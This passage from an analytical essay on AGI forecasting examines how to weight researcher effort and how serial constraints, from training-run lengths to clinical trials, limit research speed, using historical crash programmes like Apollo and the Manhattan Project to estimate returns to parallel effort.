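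This assumes that Q measures the quality of the work. Mikhail Simkin argues in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) that Q is closer to a talent for marketing, because its correlation with winning a Nobel Prize was only 0.19 in Sinatra's data. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nobel laureates are so rare that any measure of quality would have a low correlation with winning. If 1% of scientists won, and they were exactly the 1% with the highest Q, the correlation between winning and the logarithm of Q would still be only about 0.27.

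Simkin's more damaging argument is that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers, an estimate based on how misprints spread from one reference list to the next. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), Simkin shows that an updated model of random copying gives results similar to those that Sinatra and colleagues explained by Q. A paper that already appears in many reference lists gives later authors more chances to copy it, so a small early lead grows. Copying therefore affects comparisons between people, which it wouldn't do if it made up the same share of everyone's citations.

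Funding widens the gap further. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* cites a study in which applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly missed one, though the two groups must have been almost equally good. None of this work gives a factor for converting citations into useful research, but someone with a hundred times as many citations as a colleague has probably contributed much less than a hundred times as much.

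### When a field loses its leading scientists

Another way to measure leading scientists' contributions is to see what happens after they die. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, in *Superstar Extinction* (2010), studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Counting only a leading scientist's own papers therefore leaves out part of their contribution.

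But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a later study of such deaths by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found that people who had never worked with the dead star then published about 8% more in the star's subfields. Their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. A star's citations therefore partly measure work that other people would have done, or would have replaced with something different.

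Fabian Waldinger studied a much larger loss, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities starting in 1933. In physics, chemistry and mathematics, Waldinger found no sign that the colleagues who stayed became less productive, even when they lost outstanding people. But in *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger found that losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered the department's total output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings to bombing, and that only the loss of scientists had lasting effects. These figures overstate the loss to science as a whole, because many of those dismissed continued research abroad.

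These studies support giving leading scientists extra weight, mostly for their own work, but less than their citations suggest.

### Falling average ability

Between 1960 and 2017, the number of researchers in the United States rose about sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, ask how good the additional researchers were. If the people best suited to research enter first, employing a larger share of the labour force in research means hiring people less suited to it.

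Nobody measured researchers' ability directly over that period, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. They compared graduates who moved into or out of research between 2013 and 2015 with those who stayed. Movers earned about 6% less than stayers within research, but about 17% more in other graduate jobs. Switching was presumably a close choice for the movers, so their lower pay within research suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. Pay among researchers had also become more unequal since 1960, as it would if they came from a wider range of ability.

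Ekerdt and Wu fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49%. Six times as many people therefore supplied only about three times as much ability. Nearly all the fall came from the expansion of college education. A smaller share of graduates worked in research in 2017 than in 1960, which slightly raised the average.

Correcting for falling researcher ability raises Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of φ from −0.72 to 0.07, with λ at 1 and technology growing by 1.5% a year. They put headcount growth at 2.6% a year. Falling ability offsets 1.2 points of that, so it accounts for a little under half of the measured fall in research productivity. (A sixfold rise in headcount is closer to 3.1% a year, in which case the correction would raise φ from about −1.1 to −0.3.) Either way, φ is still well below 1, so the correction doesn't justify counting trials by raw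 effort.

The model's main weakness is that it attributes the entire rise in pay inequality to a wider range of ability. If employers instead began to pay more for the same differences in ability, the estimated fall is too large. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this, and point out that what their model implies about graduate pay is close to an independent estimate.

Some evidence doesn't depend on pay. In a July 2026 supplement, which puts the fall at 52.6% by 2021, Ekerdt and Wu compare aptitude scores from two American surveys of young people, begun in 1979 and 1997. Scores were lower and more spread out in the later survey among those who became scientists and engineers, but not among everyone else. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that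 the later inventors may have had less experience, or more to learn before they could contribute.

A single field needn't follow the national pattern. AI can grow by attracting strong people from physics or mathematics, and from all over the world, so the average ability of its researchers might rise for a time. The dilution that Ekerdt and Wu describe comes from research taking a larger share of the labour force, and it ends when that share stops growing.

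### Four ways to weight a series

Weighting every researcher equally works if average ability is constant. Otherwise, the growth rate is off by the rate at which average ability changes. If headcount grows by 10% a year and average ability falls by 2% a year, effective headcount grows by about 8% a year.

Weighting researchers by pay gives less weight to weaker ones, but still too much. Shockley noted that a laboratory's best researcher might earn 50–100% more than the average while producing ten times as much. Dividing total spending by average pay can also completely hide a decline in average ability. Suppose 100 researchers earn $100,000 each, and a later workforce of 200, half as able on average, earns $50,000 each. Total spending is $10 million in both cases. Dividing it by average pay gives 100 researchers and then 200, which is the headcount. Dividing it by the pay of a person of fixed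 ability gives 100 both times, which is correct because the later researchers are twice as many but half as able. Ekerdt and Wu argue that this problem biases Bloom and colleagues' series, which divides spending by an average pay that falls when average ability does.

Citations have a similar problem. Larger fields produce more citations, so analysts usually compare each paper's count with those of other papers from the same year. But if the average weight is 1 every year, the weighted total always equals the number of papers and can't reveal a general decline in quality. These weights can show who contributes most within a year, but comparing years requires a link between them, such as inventors who patent in the same year but started at different times.

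The strictest method is to count only authors who publish at leading conferences or journals. This is reasonable if everyone else contributes little, but the count then depends on how many papers the organisers accept. It grows about as fast as the field if they accept a fixed share of submissions, but barely grows if they accept a fixed number, however many excellent researchers there are.

### When the best researchers become a smaller share

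Suppose a field starts with 100 researchers, all of them excellent. Its total headcount grows by 12% a year, but the number of excellent researchers grows by only 4%. After 30 years it has about 3,000 researchers, of whom 324 are excellent. The number of times cumulative effort will double over the next sixteen years depends on how much work an ordinary researcher does compared with an excellent one.

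| Work done by an ordinary researcher, relative to an excellent one | Doublings of cumulative effort in the next 16 years |
|---|---|
| The same | 2.7 |
| Half | 2.5 |
| A tenth | 1.8 |
| None | 1.2 |

If each doubling has a 4% chance of producing AGI, the chance over those sixteen years is 10% when everyone counts equally and 5% when only the excellent researchers count. The lower figure requires the extreme assumption that ordinary researchers contribute nothing. If they do half as much as excellent ones, the chance stays close to 10%.

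The slowdown is also temporary unless ordinary researchers contribute nothing. If they do a tenth as much as the excellent ones, weighted headcount grows by 8% a year at the start of the sixteen years and 10% by the end. The growth rate gradually approaches 12%, because ordinary researchers come to do nearly all the work and average ability has little further to fall.

If the number of excellent researchers had also grown by 12% a year, all four rows would show 2.7 doublings. Any constant weighting multiplies past and future effort by the same number, which cancels out in the ratio used to measure log effort. Constant weighting doesn't affect the result for raw effort either, provided the first-trial probability changes to match.

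Drift in ability can also partly cancel, because Davidson's log-effort forecast depends on the ratio of AI's growth rate to the average field's, which is about 2.6 (11% to 4.3%). Subtracting Ekerdt and Wu's 1.2 points from the AI figure alone lowers the ratio to 2.3, but subtracting it from both raises the ratio to 3.2. If ability falls in proportion to each field's growth rate, the ratio doesn't change. A forecaster who discounts AI's headcount for falling ability therefore has to do the same for the comparison fields, which may raise the forecast.

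Forecasters also risk counting the same dilution twice. Suppose the newest researchers are half as able as the average. Hiring 1% more people then adds only 0.5% to total ability, and a study based on headcounts would find a λ of 0.5 even if researchers never got in one another's way. A forecaster who uses that estimate has already allowed for weaker recruits and shouldn't also reduce the headcount.

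## Steps in research that cannot be done in parallel

Adding up researcher-years ignores the order in which work has to happen, even if a forecaster weights the researchers carefully. A cell culture can't start until someone has prepared the cells, and adding biologists doesn't make it grow faster. Steps that must wait for an earlier step and that more people can't shorten are serial constraints. They are the main reason to think that time itself contributes to research, as forecasters assume when they count each calendar year as a trial.

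### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how serial steps limit a computer with many processors. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence, and N processors split the rest evenly, the job runs faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose a project would take one researcher ten years, and two of those years go to steps that must be done one after another. Ten researchers would finish in 2.8 years, 3.6 times as fast as one. A hundred would finish in 2.08 years, 4.8 times as fast. Adding more researchers can't bring the time below two years, so the speedup can't exceed five times.

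In this example λ falls as the team grows, from 0.8 for a single researcher to 0.5 for a team of four, 0.29 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred. This illustrates Trammell's worry about applying an ordinary λ to a sudden surge.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems. If a hundred researchers spend the same two years on the serial steps and then eight years working in parallel, they take as long as the lone researcher but do 80 times as much work. The extra work helps if AGI depends on finding one good design among many, because a wider search is more likely to include it, but not if AGI depends on a fixed list of results that each build on the one before.

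### Adding people to a software team

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and added programmers when the project fell behind. He later concluded that this had delayed it further, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what became known as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification, but two solid mechanisms underlie it.

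Training new people is one step that cannot be done in parallel. Suppose ten programmers have one month of work left, and their manager adds five newcomers who need a month to learn the system. Each newcomer takes up half of an experienced programmer's time during that month, so the team does only 7.5 person-months of work instead of 10 and finishes about five days late. If the project had ten months left, the same newcomers would bring the finish forward by almost three months, because they would have time after training to make up for the lost work.

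The other mechanism is communication. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45 pairs and a team of twenty has 190. If everyone had to spend 1% of their time keeping up with each colleague, a team of 50 would do the work of about 25 people, and a team of 100 would do the work of one. Real teams avoid this by dividing the work so that most pairs never need to talk, which is easier for some projects than for others.

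Researchers have since looked for these losses in open-source software, where public records show who changed which code. Two groups at ETH Zurich reached opposite conclusions. Didier Sornette's group found that output rose more than proportionally with team size in 104 of 164 projects, while Ingo Scholtes's group found that it rose less than proportionally in all 58 of theirs. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette attributed the disagreement to the choice of projects, because Sornette's group had studied mostly small ones and Scholtes's had deliberately picked large ones.

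That was the smaller part of the explanation. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied each group's method to the other group's projects. With Sornette's method, they found more-than-proportional growth in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, they found less-than-proportional growth in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could trace. Sornette's group seems to have dropped estimates that weren't statistically significant, which removed many of the low ones. Scholtes's group included the first days of each project, when a few developers may upload code they wrote earlier, which can make small teams look very productive.

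The best of these tests is probably Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), *Big Data = Big Insights?*, although Scholtes co-wrote it. They sampled 201 projects across the range of team sizes, from two people to more than a thousand, and excluded unusually large uploads. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, those twice as large produced 22% to 30% less per member. Doubling a team would then multiply total output by 1.4 to 1.56, a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6. Output per person was also much lower where developers spent more of their time changing other people's code, as would be expected if coordination were the problem.

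These figures describe the amount of code changed, which is a poor measure of progress. Team size also included anyone who had contributed within 42 weeks, so large projects may look unproductive partly because they attract more occasional helpers. None of the tests covers late projects, so they can't confirm Brooks's law itself. They do suggest that larger teams lose some output per person but still get more done in total, which supports a λ below 1 but not a λ of 0.

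### How long experiments take

Medicine has some of the longest experiments. The American trade association BIO examined drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that successful drugs took 10.5 years on average to get from the first human trial to approval. Enrolling more people can shorten some trials. If a vaccine trial needs 150 cases of a disease, and 0.5% of participants catch it each month, 10,000 participants will produce enough cases in three months and 30,000 in one. But if doctors want to know how patients are doing a year after treatment, a trial of any size takes at least a year. They can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour has shrunk, but it may not predict survival.

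Automation has similar limits in the laboratory. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) points out that cells have maximum growth rates and that enzymes work at their own speed. Laboratory robots save time mainly by running many experiments at once and around the clock, and much less by doing any one task faster.

Training a large AI model is also an experiment, and it takes months. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020 and GPT-4 took 95 days. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days, and xAI's Grok 3, released in 2025, took 90. Training time has grown much less than the amount of computation, because developers have used more and faster chips in parallel. Grok 3 used about 740 million times as much computation as AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, but took only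 16 times as long to train.

Training does have a serial core. It adjusts the model in a long series of steps, each of which starts from the result of the last. With more chips, developers can process more examples at each step, which makes each adjustment more accurate and reduces the number of steps. McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2018 that the trade-off is roughly

(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

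where

- S is the number of steps and E is the number of examples processed;
- S_min and E_min are the lowest values of each that could reach the same performance.

Training in twice the minimum number of steps takes twice the minimum number of examples. Training in 10% more than the minimum number of steps takes 11 times the minimum number of examples. A developer can't reduce the number of steps below the minimum, S_min, by buying more chips, although faster chips shorten each step and a better training method can lower S_min.

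Most developers probably keep their runs well short of that limit for economic reasons. A developer who needs a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and algorithms. If improvements raise the value of a day's training at a continuous rate g, a run of length T ending on a fixed date achieves an amount proportional to T · e^(−gT), which is highest when T is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold for the same money. These rates give a g of about 1.4 a year and a best length of 8.6 months. Training times at the frontier have been growing 1.4-fold a year, which would bring them to this length around 2027.

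Training runs can be shorter than the limit, which falls when progress speeds up. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would be 4.6 months. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post, found that past runs mostly stayed within the limits of Epoch AI's original model, but that the data didn't support the model's account of how developers choose the length. Either way, the length of a frontier run is largely a choice, so we shouldn't treat it as fixed.

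### When small experiments can replace a long one

Many short experiments can replace a long one if researchers need more observations, but not if they need to observe the same thing for longer. Twelve one-month drug trials can't reveal a side effect that appears after a year. In AI, developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to a large model, which works if the curve keeps its shape. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that some extrapolations from very small models already succeed, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

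Researchers often use short experiments to choose what to test in a long one. The AI agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) ran about 130 substantial training experiments. The median experiment took about two and a half hours, but confirming a result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, took days.

Parallel experiments are especially useful where results come back quickly. The AI research agent *AIRA2* (2026) uses a pool of chips that work independently, so the number of experiments per hour rises in proportion to the number of chips. On a set of machine-learning problems, it reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours, and tripling the time to 72 hours raised this only to 83.1%. Unlike most open-ended research, though, these problems come with a score to aim for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)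 mentions the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model as one of the bottlenecks that such tests leave out.

For *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents eight chips and up to 16 or 24 hours to improve a small language model. In the runs with usable logs, the agents spent between 35% and 95% of the time waiting for training and grading. By Amdahl's formula, making everything else instantaneous would make the work 2.9 times as fast if waiting took 35% of the time, and 1.05 times as fast if it took 95%.

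An agent with more chips could have run some of the training jobs side by side, so not all of that waiting was serial. But in one of the case studies, a later step depended on an earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was working on a model that operates a computer terminal, and it tested five versions in turn. The first solved 5 of 50 practice tasks. To make the third, which solved 13, the agent trained the first version further on examples of behaviour that its original training data lacked. With more chips, the agent could have tried several third versions at once, but it would still have had to train the first version beforehand.

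### Slow careers and slow recognition

People take time to train too. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the growth equation) argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. The age at which American inventors got their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade. In a 2010 study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, Jones estimated that they began producing major ideas eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. Researchers can share the burden by specialising and working in teams, and Jones found that inventors were doing more of both.

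Long training delays the effect of a hiring boom, but it doesn't slow a field that has been taking people in steadily, because those who started training years ago are now ready to work. A field can also avoid the wait by recruiting people already trained in other fields.

New knowledge may also take years to become useful. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, linked American patents to scientific papers through their citations. Patents that cited a paper directly came about seven years after it on average, and the gap was longer when the link ran through other patents. The delay can be much shorter than this average. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-1, which uses it, a year later.

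Some papers are overlooked for much longer. In 2015 Ke and colleagues searched millions of papers for "sleeping beauties", which get few citations for years and then many. One was Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, whose citations rose sharply about a century later. It describes the basis of a now-standard method for simplifying large datasets, but few people in 1901 had such datasets or a machine that could process them.

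### Waiting for money, equipment or attention

Pearson's idea was delayed a hundred years because other people first had to build computers, and perhaps because readers hadn't noticed it, not because it needed that long to mature. We can tell a serial constraint from a shortage by asking whether more money, more equipment or wider reading would have shortened the delay.

Many long waits are due partly to a lack of money and partly to steps that must happen in order. When the European physics laboratory CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it planned to build the machine in two stages because money was short. Contributions from other countries soon allowed it to switch to a single stage. But however much money CERN had, physicists could not analyse the collisions until the collider was built.

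Neural networks are the obvious example in AI. In 2012, AlexNet combined methods that researchers had mostly worked out by the 1990s with a large collection of images and much faster chips. Part of the delay was a wait for equipment, which a better-funded field might have shortened.

This distinction affects the choice of unit. A shortage of money or equipment should ease as a field gets richer, so a forecaster who counts the resulting delay as calendar time will overestimate how long it lasts. Chu and Evans suggest that a shortage of attention may get worse as a field grows. That would lower λ, but progress still wouldn't depend on the date.

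In principle, an experiment can separate the two explanations. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), AI agents producing research papers spent 67% to 83% of their time running experiments. Rerunning some of the projects on much faster chips barely changed the papers' scores, which suggests that computing power wasn't limiting the agents. But the scores measured quality, not speed, so the limit could have been the agents' ability rather than any serial step.

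Chan and colleagues consider long training runs the most important time-consuming process in AI research, but they say there is no direct evidence of how much such processes limit overall progress. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, or by finding methods that need less training. It is unclear whether this would be enough for a workforce of very fast AI researchers.

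### Several goals instead of one

Because AGI may need several advances, Davidson tried a conjunctive model, in which people must achieve several independent goals in any order. Each goal has the same first-trial probability, and the chance of achieving it in a given year falls with each failure, as the chance of AGI did in the original model.

With calendar-year trials and one virtual success, the probability of achieving a single goal within n years is n/(γ + n − 1), where γ is 1 divided by the first-trial probability. The probability of achieving all of k goals is

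(n/(γ + n − 1))^k

With one goal, a γ of 300 gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years. Davidson keeps this 25% fixed and adjusts γ for the number of goals. With two goals, each must have a 50% chance over the century, which makes γ about 101. The chance of achieving both in the first year is then about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 for a single goal.

| Number of goals | Chance of AGI in the first 10 years | Chance in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, given no AGI by 2020 |
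|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 5.4% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 25% | 6.9% |

Early success becomes much less likely. The forecast for 2036 rises slightly because the total probability for the century is fixed, so any probability removed from the early decades must be added to later ones.

Davidson's sequential model is closer to a serial constraint, because people must complete the steps in order, at most one per year. With ten steps, nobody can succeed in the first nine years, but after about fifty years the annual chance of success is higher than in the single-goal model. The conjunctive model has the same effect, but it is weaker.

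Both results depend on not knowing how many goals remain. If we knew that both goals in the two-goal model were still unmet in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 0.8% instead of 5.4%. Davidson also assumes that the goals are independent, which he admits is fairly unrealistic, since success with one should make us more hopeful about the others.

The choice to hold the hundred-year chance fixed also matters. If someone instead started with a first-trial probability of 1/1000, held the 500-year chance fixed and assumed 100 goals, AGI within the first century would be almost impossible. Davidson thinks it unreasonable to be confident in this view but gives it some weight. So assuming several goals makes little difference to later forecasts only if the forecaster has already allowed for those goals in the long-run chance of success.

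### Minimum durations and constant yearly chances

Counting each calendar year as a trial assumes that the chance of AGI is the same every year, but most of the mechanisms here don't make it constant. If AGI needs one more experiment that takes two years, the chance is zero until the experiment ends, and the two-year minimum is no evidence about the chance in any later year. The forecaster should rule out the first two years and count later trials in whatever unit seemed best before. The follow-up period in a clinical trial and the minimum number of steps in a training run work the same way.

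Training researchers and turning papers into technology both delay the results of research. If work takes eight years to produce results, the relevant total is the effort accumulated up to eight years ago. In a field growing at 11% a year, that total is less than half of today's, but it doubles just as often, so a forecast in log effort hardly changes. The delay matters much more after a sudden boom, because none of the new work counts at first. Communication overhead instead reduces what each extra person adds, which a lower λ already accounts for.

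A constant yearly chance of AGI would require something like a fixed cycle of attempts. Suppose the field can test one new design a year, each design has the same unknown chance of being AGI, and extra researchers can neither shorten the cycle nor improve the design. Calendar years would then be the right unit for counting trials. Frontier training runs come closest to this in AI, but they don't fit it well. Their length has changed severalfold since GPT-3, and several companies train models at the same time, so there are several trials a year unless all the designs would fail for the same reasons. A bigger staff can also run more small experiments first and choose a better design for the large run.

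Even with a fixed cycle, the yearly chance of AGI is constant only if a single success is enough. Suppose AGI takes ten steps in sequence, each with a 10% chance of being completed in any year. The average wait is a hundred years, but the chance of finishing in the tenth year is one in ten billion, and the yearly chance then climbs slowly towards 10%. Serial steps are therefore a good reason to doubt that a hiring boom will produce AGI within a year or two, but they only weakly support counting every year since 1956 as an equal trial.

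## Crash programmes and how much time they saved

Governments sometimes try to reach a goal sooner by putting far more money and people into it than usual. If λ is close to 1, such a crash programme should reach the goal much sooner at little extra total cost, because twice as many people finish in half the time. If λ is close to 0, most of the extra money is wasted.

### Paying to run approaches in parallel

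In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966), the economist F. M. Scherer studied why faster research costs more money even when researchers don't get in each other's way. Scherer imagined a team with several possible approaches to a problem. Each approach has the same chance of working, costs the same and takes one period to try. The team can try them one after another and stop at the first success, or try them all at once.

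If ten approaches each have a 20% chance of working, there is an 89% chance that at least one works. Trying all ten at once takes one period. Trying them one at a time takes 4.5 periods on average but uses only 4.5 approaches, because a success usually makes the later ones unnecessary. Trying them in two batches of five takes 1.3 periods and uses 6.6 approaches on average. Cutting the average time from 4.5 periods to 1.3 therefore requires about two extra approaches, while cutting it from 1.3 to one requires more than three more.

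The waste depends on how likely each approach is to succeed. Running ten at once makes progress 4.5 times as fast here, which is a λ of 0.65. If each approach has a 50% chance, running ten at once is only twice as fast as running one, and λ is 0.3. If each has a 1% chance, it is 9.6 times as fast and λ is 0.98, because two approaches rarely succeed together. A field where each approach is unlikely to work therefore loses little by trying many at once.

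This requires independent approaches that people can list beforehand. Scherer points out that working in sequence becomes more attractive when a team learns from each attempt. He also warns that parallel teams inside one organisation tend to follow the ideas its leaders favour, and cites the US Air Force's early attachment to one way of protecting missiles from the heat of re-entry.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told Scherer that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to an example by the economist Richard Nelson that shows how this can happen. An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a design that is quick and cheap to finish. Building two prototypes at once instead of one cuts the expected time from 58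 months to 51 and the expected cost from $90 million to $88 million. But Scherer found that building up to three prototypes in turn, dropping each bad one, is cheaper still. This plan costs $80 million on average and takes 66 months, so building two at once saves 15 months but costs $8 million more.

Hardly any firm runs the same project twice at different speeds, so measurements are scarce. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) collected data on the trade-off for 29 new products, and analysed what determines the percentage rise in cost for each 1% of time saved. A commonly quoted range for this figure is 1% to 2%. It converts easily to a λ. Total cost is roughly staff multiplied by time, so if saving 1% of the time raises total cost by ε%, the staff has to grow by about (1 + ε)%, and

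λ = 1/(1 + ε)

An ε of 1 gives a λ of 0.5, and an ε of 2 gives 0.33. Both values fall within the 0.2 to 0.75 range that seemed reasonable for ordinary research, but they describe product development and depend on people's guesses about schedules their firms never followed.

In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) named the losses from rushing "time compression diseconomies". They were explaining why a firm can't quickly copy a rival's expertise. In one of their examples, business students on a one-year course may learn less than students on a two-year course, even if the school doubles every input except time. Similarly, they say that spending on research at a given rate for some period adds more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long.

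Dierickx and Cool conclude that crash research programmes typically achieve less for the same money than slower ones. In the growth equation, this means that λ is below 1. If λ is 0.75, doubling the rate of spending and halving the time still yields 84% as much progress, which a government in a hurry may accept.

### Four programmes that reached their goals

The best-known crash programmes all succeeded, at very different scales.

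| Programme | Start of the push | Goal reached | Peak staff | Cost in dollars of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | December 1941 | July 1945 (3.6 years) | About 125,000 | About $2 billion |
| Apollo | May 1961 | July 1969 (8.2 years) | About 400,000 | About $25 billion |
| Mass-produced penicillin | Summer 1941 | 1944 (about 3 years) | No reliable count | About $30 million for plants |
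| Covid-19 vaccines under Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | December 2020 (7 months) | No reliable count | About $18 billion |

Most of these people and most of this money went into building and making things, so the figures greatly overstate the research.

**The Manhattan Project.** When the United States entered the war, physicists had known about nuclear fission for three years, but nobody had yet produced a chain reaction. According to Gross and Sampat's *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020), the early work was run by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the government's wartime research agency. It had five possible ways of making material for a bomb and did not know which would work at scale, so its advisers proposed building pilot plants for all five. Scherer notes that each was expected to cost about $100 million, and that the favourites changed several times.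 In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two most promising methods, but within about a year the government had cancelled its production plant.

Some steps still had to wait for earlier ones. The first reactor ran in December 1942, but it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb, so engineers had to build much larger ones. In 1944, physicists measured plutonium from a reactor and found that it would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. They couldn't have made that measurement before they had a reactor. The replacement design took another year.

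Britain's bomb programme suggests how long a smaller American effort would have taken. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947, with scientists who had worked on the American one, and tested it in October 1952. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949 after a very large effort and with the help of spies. Both countries already knew that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they started, so an American programme at Britain's pace would probably have taken well over six years. But Britain's pace also depended on its industry and postwar shortages, not just the number of researchers.

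**Apollo.** When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, only one American had been to space, for fifteen minutes. But engineers already understood the physics, and work on the large rocket engines had begun. Flight testing was the part that had to be done in sequence. Astronauts had to practise meeting and docking in orbit, and crews flew around the Moon twice before anyone tried to land.

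It is hard to say when people would have landed on the Moon without Apollo. No other country has landed anyone there, and nobody has returned to the surface since 1972. If it would have taken many more decades, that is because no government would have paid for it. Apollo shows that funding can determine whether a project happens at all, which is a separate question from how much doubling the staff would speed it up.

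**Penicillin.** Alexander Fleming described penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1929. An Oxford team purified it ten years later but couldn't make enough to test it properly, so Howard Florey, one of the team's leaders, went to the United States for help in 1941. In 1942 American firms were making 40 million units a month, enough for about 40 patients. By June 1945 they were making nearly 650 billion a month, enough for 650,000. Twenty firms took part, and the government helped them share techniques and obtain equipment.

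OSRD put most of its own penicillin research money into trying to make the drug chemically. Its medical leaders thought this would be cheaper and easier than growing mould, and some chemists promised results within months. They failed, and a laboratory synthesis came only in 1957. According to Gross and Sampat, the chemical work may even have slowed the successful approach, fermentation, because firms hesitated to build plants that a chemical process could make worthless. Scherer's model doesn't include this drawback of parallel approaches.

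Without the war, penicillin would probably have reached the public some years later. The slow pace of the ten years between Fleming's paper and the Oxford work is a poor guide to how quickly firms would have developed the drug, because by 1941 they could see that it worked.

**Operation Warp Speed.** The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, took about four years in the 1960s. The first Covid-19 vaccines took eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome. Researchers had already spent years on messenger-RNA vaccines and related coronaviruses, so they had a candidate within weeks. Operation Warp Speed, which the American government launched in May 2020, paid for several vaccines at once and for factories to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The country also had far more research capacity than in 1940, a difference that *Crisis Innovation Policy from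 World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) considers when it compares the Covid-19 effort with the wartime one.

Large trials began in late July. Participants needed two doses three or four weeks apart, and then enough of them had to catch the disease. American regulators also wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. The serial steps were the follow-up and the gap between doses.

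Operation Warp Speed's contribution is uncertain because Pfizer took no development money from it, although the government promised to buy its vaccine. Pfizer received authorisation on 11 December 2020, a week before Moderna, which had taken large development grants. Much of the speed therefore came from the science, the guaranteed demand and the high rate of infection, and did not depend on the grants. The grants probably did more to increase the number of vaccines and the supply of doses than to bring forward the first vaccine.

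### A rough λ from Apollo's budget

Apollo is the only one of the four programmes for which officials calculated at the time what a faster schedule would cost. In autumn 1962 Brainerd Holmes, the head of NASA's crewed programme, wanted another $400 million that year to bring the landing forward. His superiors disagreed. Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, thought the planned budgets of $2.058 billion for fiscal 1963 and $3.402 billion for fiscal 1964 would be enough for a landing in 1967, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft. NASA's account of the dispute puts the projected cost of the whole of Apollo at $16.4 billion through 1967.

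Budget papers from that November put the gain from about this much money at six months, moving the landing from late to mid-1967. About five years remained, so the saving was 10% of the time. The extra $400 million was 2.4% of the projected total. Spending 1.024 times as much in 0.9 times as long means spending 1.14 times as fast, and finishing in 0.9 times as long means progressing 1.11 times as fast. So

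λ = log 1.11 / log 1.14 ≈ 0.8

This estimate of λ is probably too high. The $400 million was the increase for a single budget year, and a faster schedule might have needed more later. If the full extra cost was four times as large, λ is 0.53. If the money would have saved three months instead of six, λ is 0.68, and if both are true, it is 0.36. The estimate could also be too low. In a note to *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962*, Seamans remembers the proposal as moving the landing from 1967 to 1966. If that meant saving a full year for the same $400 million, λ would be 0.9.

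More seriously, the schedule was wrong. A NASA plan for a landing in late 1966 would have moved the first crewed flight on the Saturn C-1B rocket from May 1966 to October 1965. The flight took place in October 1968, 29 months after the original date, partly because a fire had killed three astronauts on the ground. A promised saving of six months means little when the schedule slipped by that much. A λ of 0.4 to 0.8 fairly summarises what the planners believed, but the true value could have been zero.

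Even if the planners were right, they were estimating the effect of spending 14% faster on a project whose design was mostly settled. Their estimate is weak evidence about what happens when a field suddenly becomes ten times as large.

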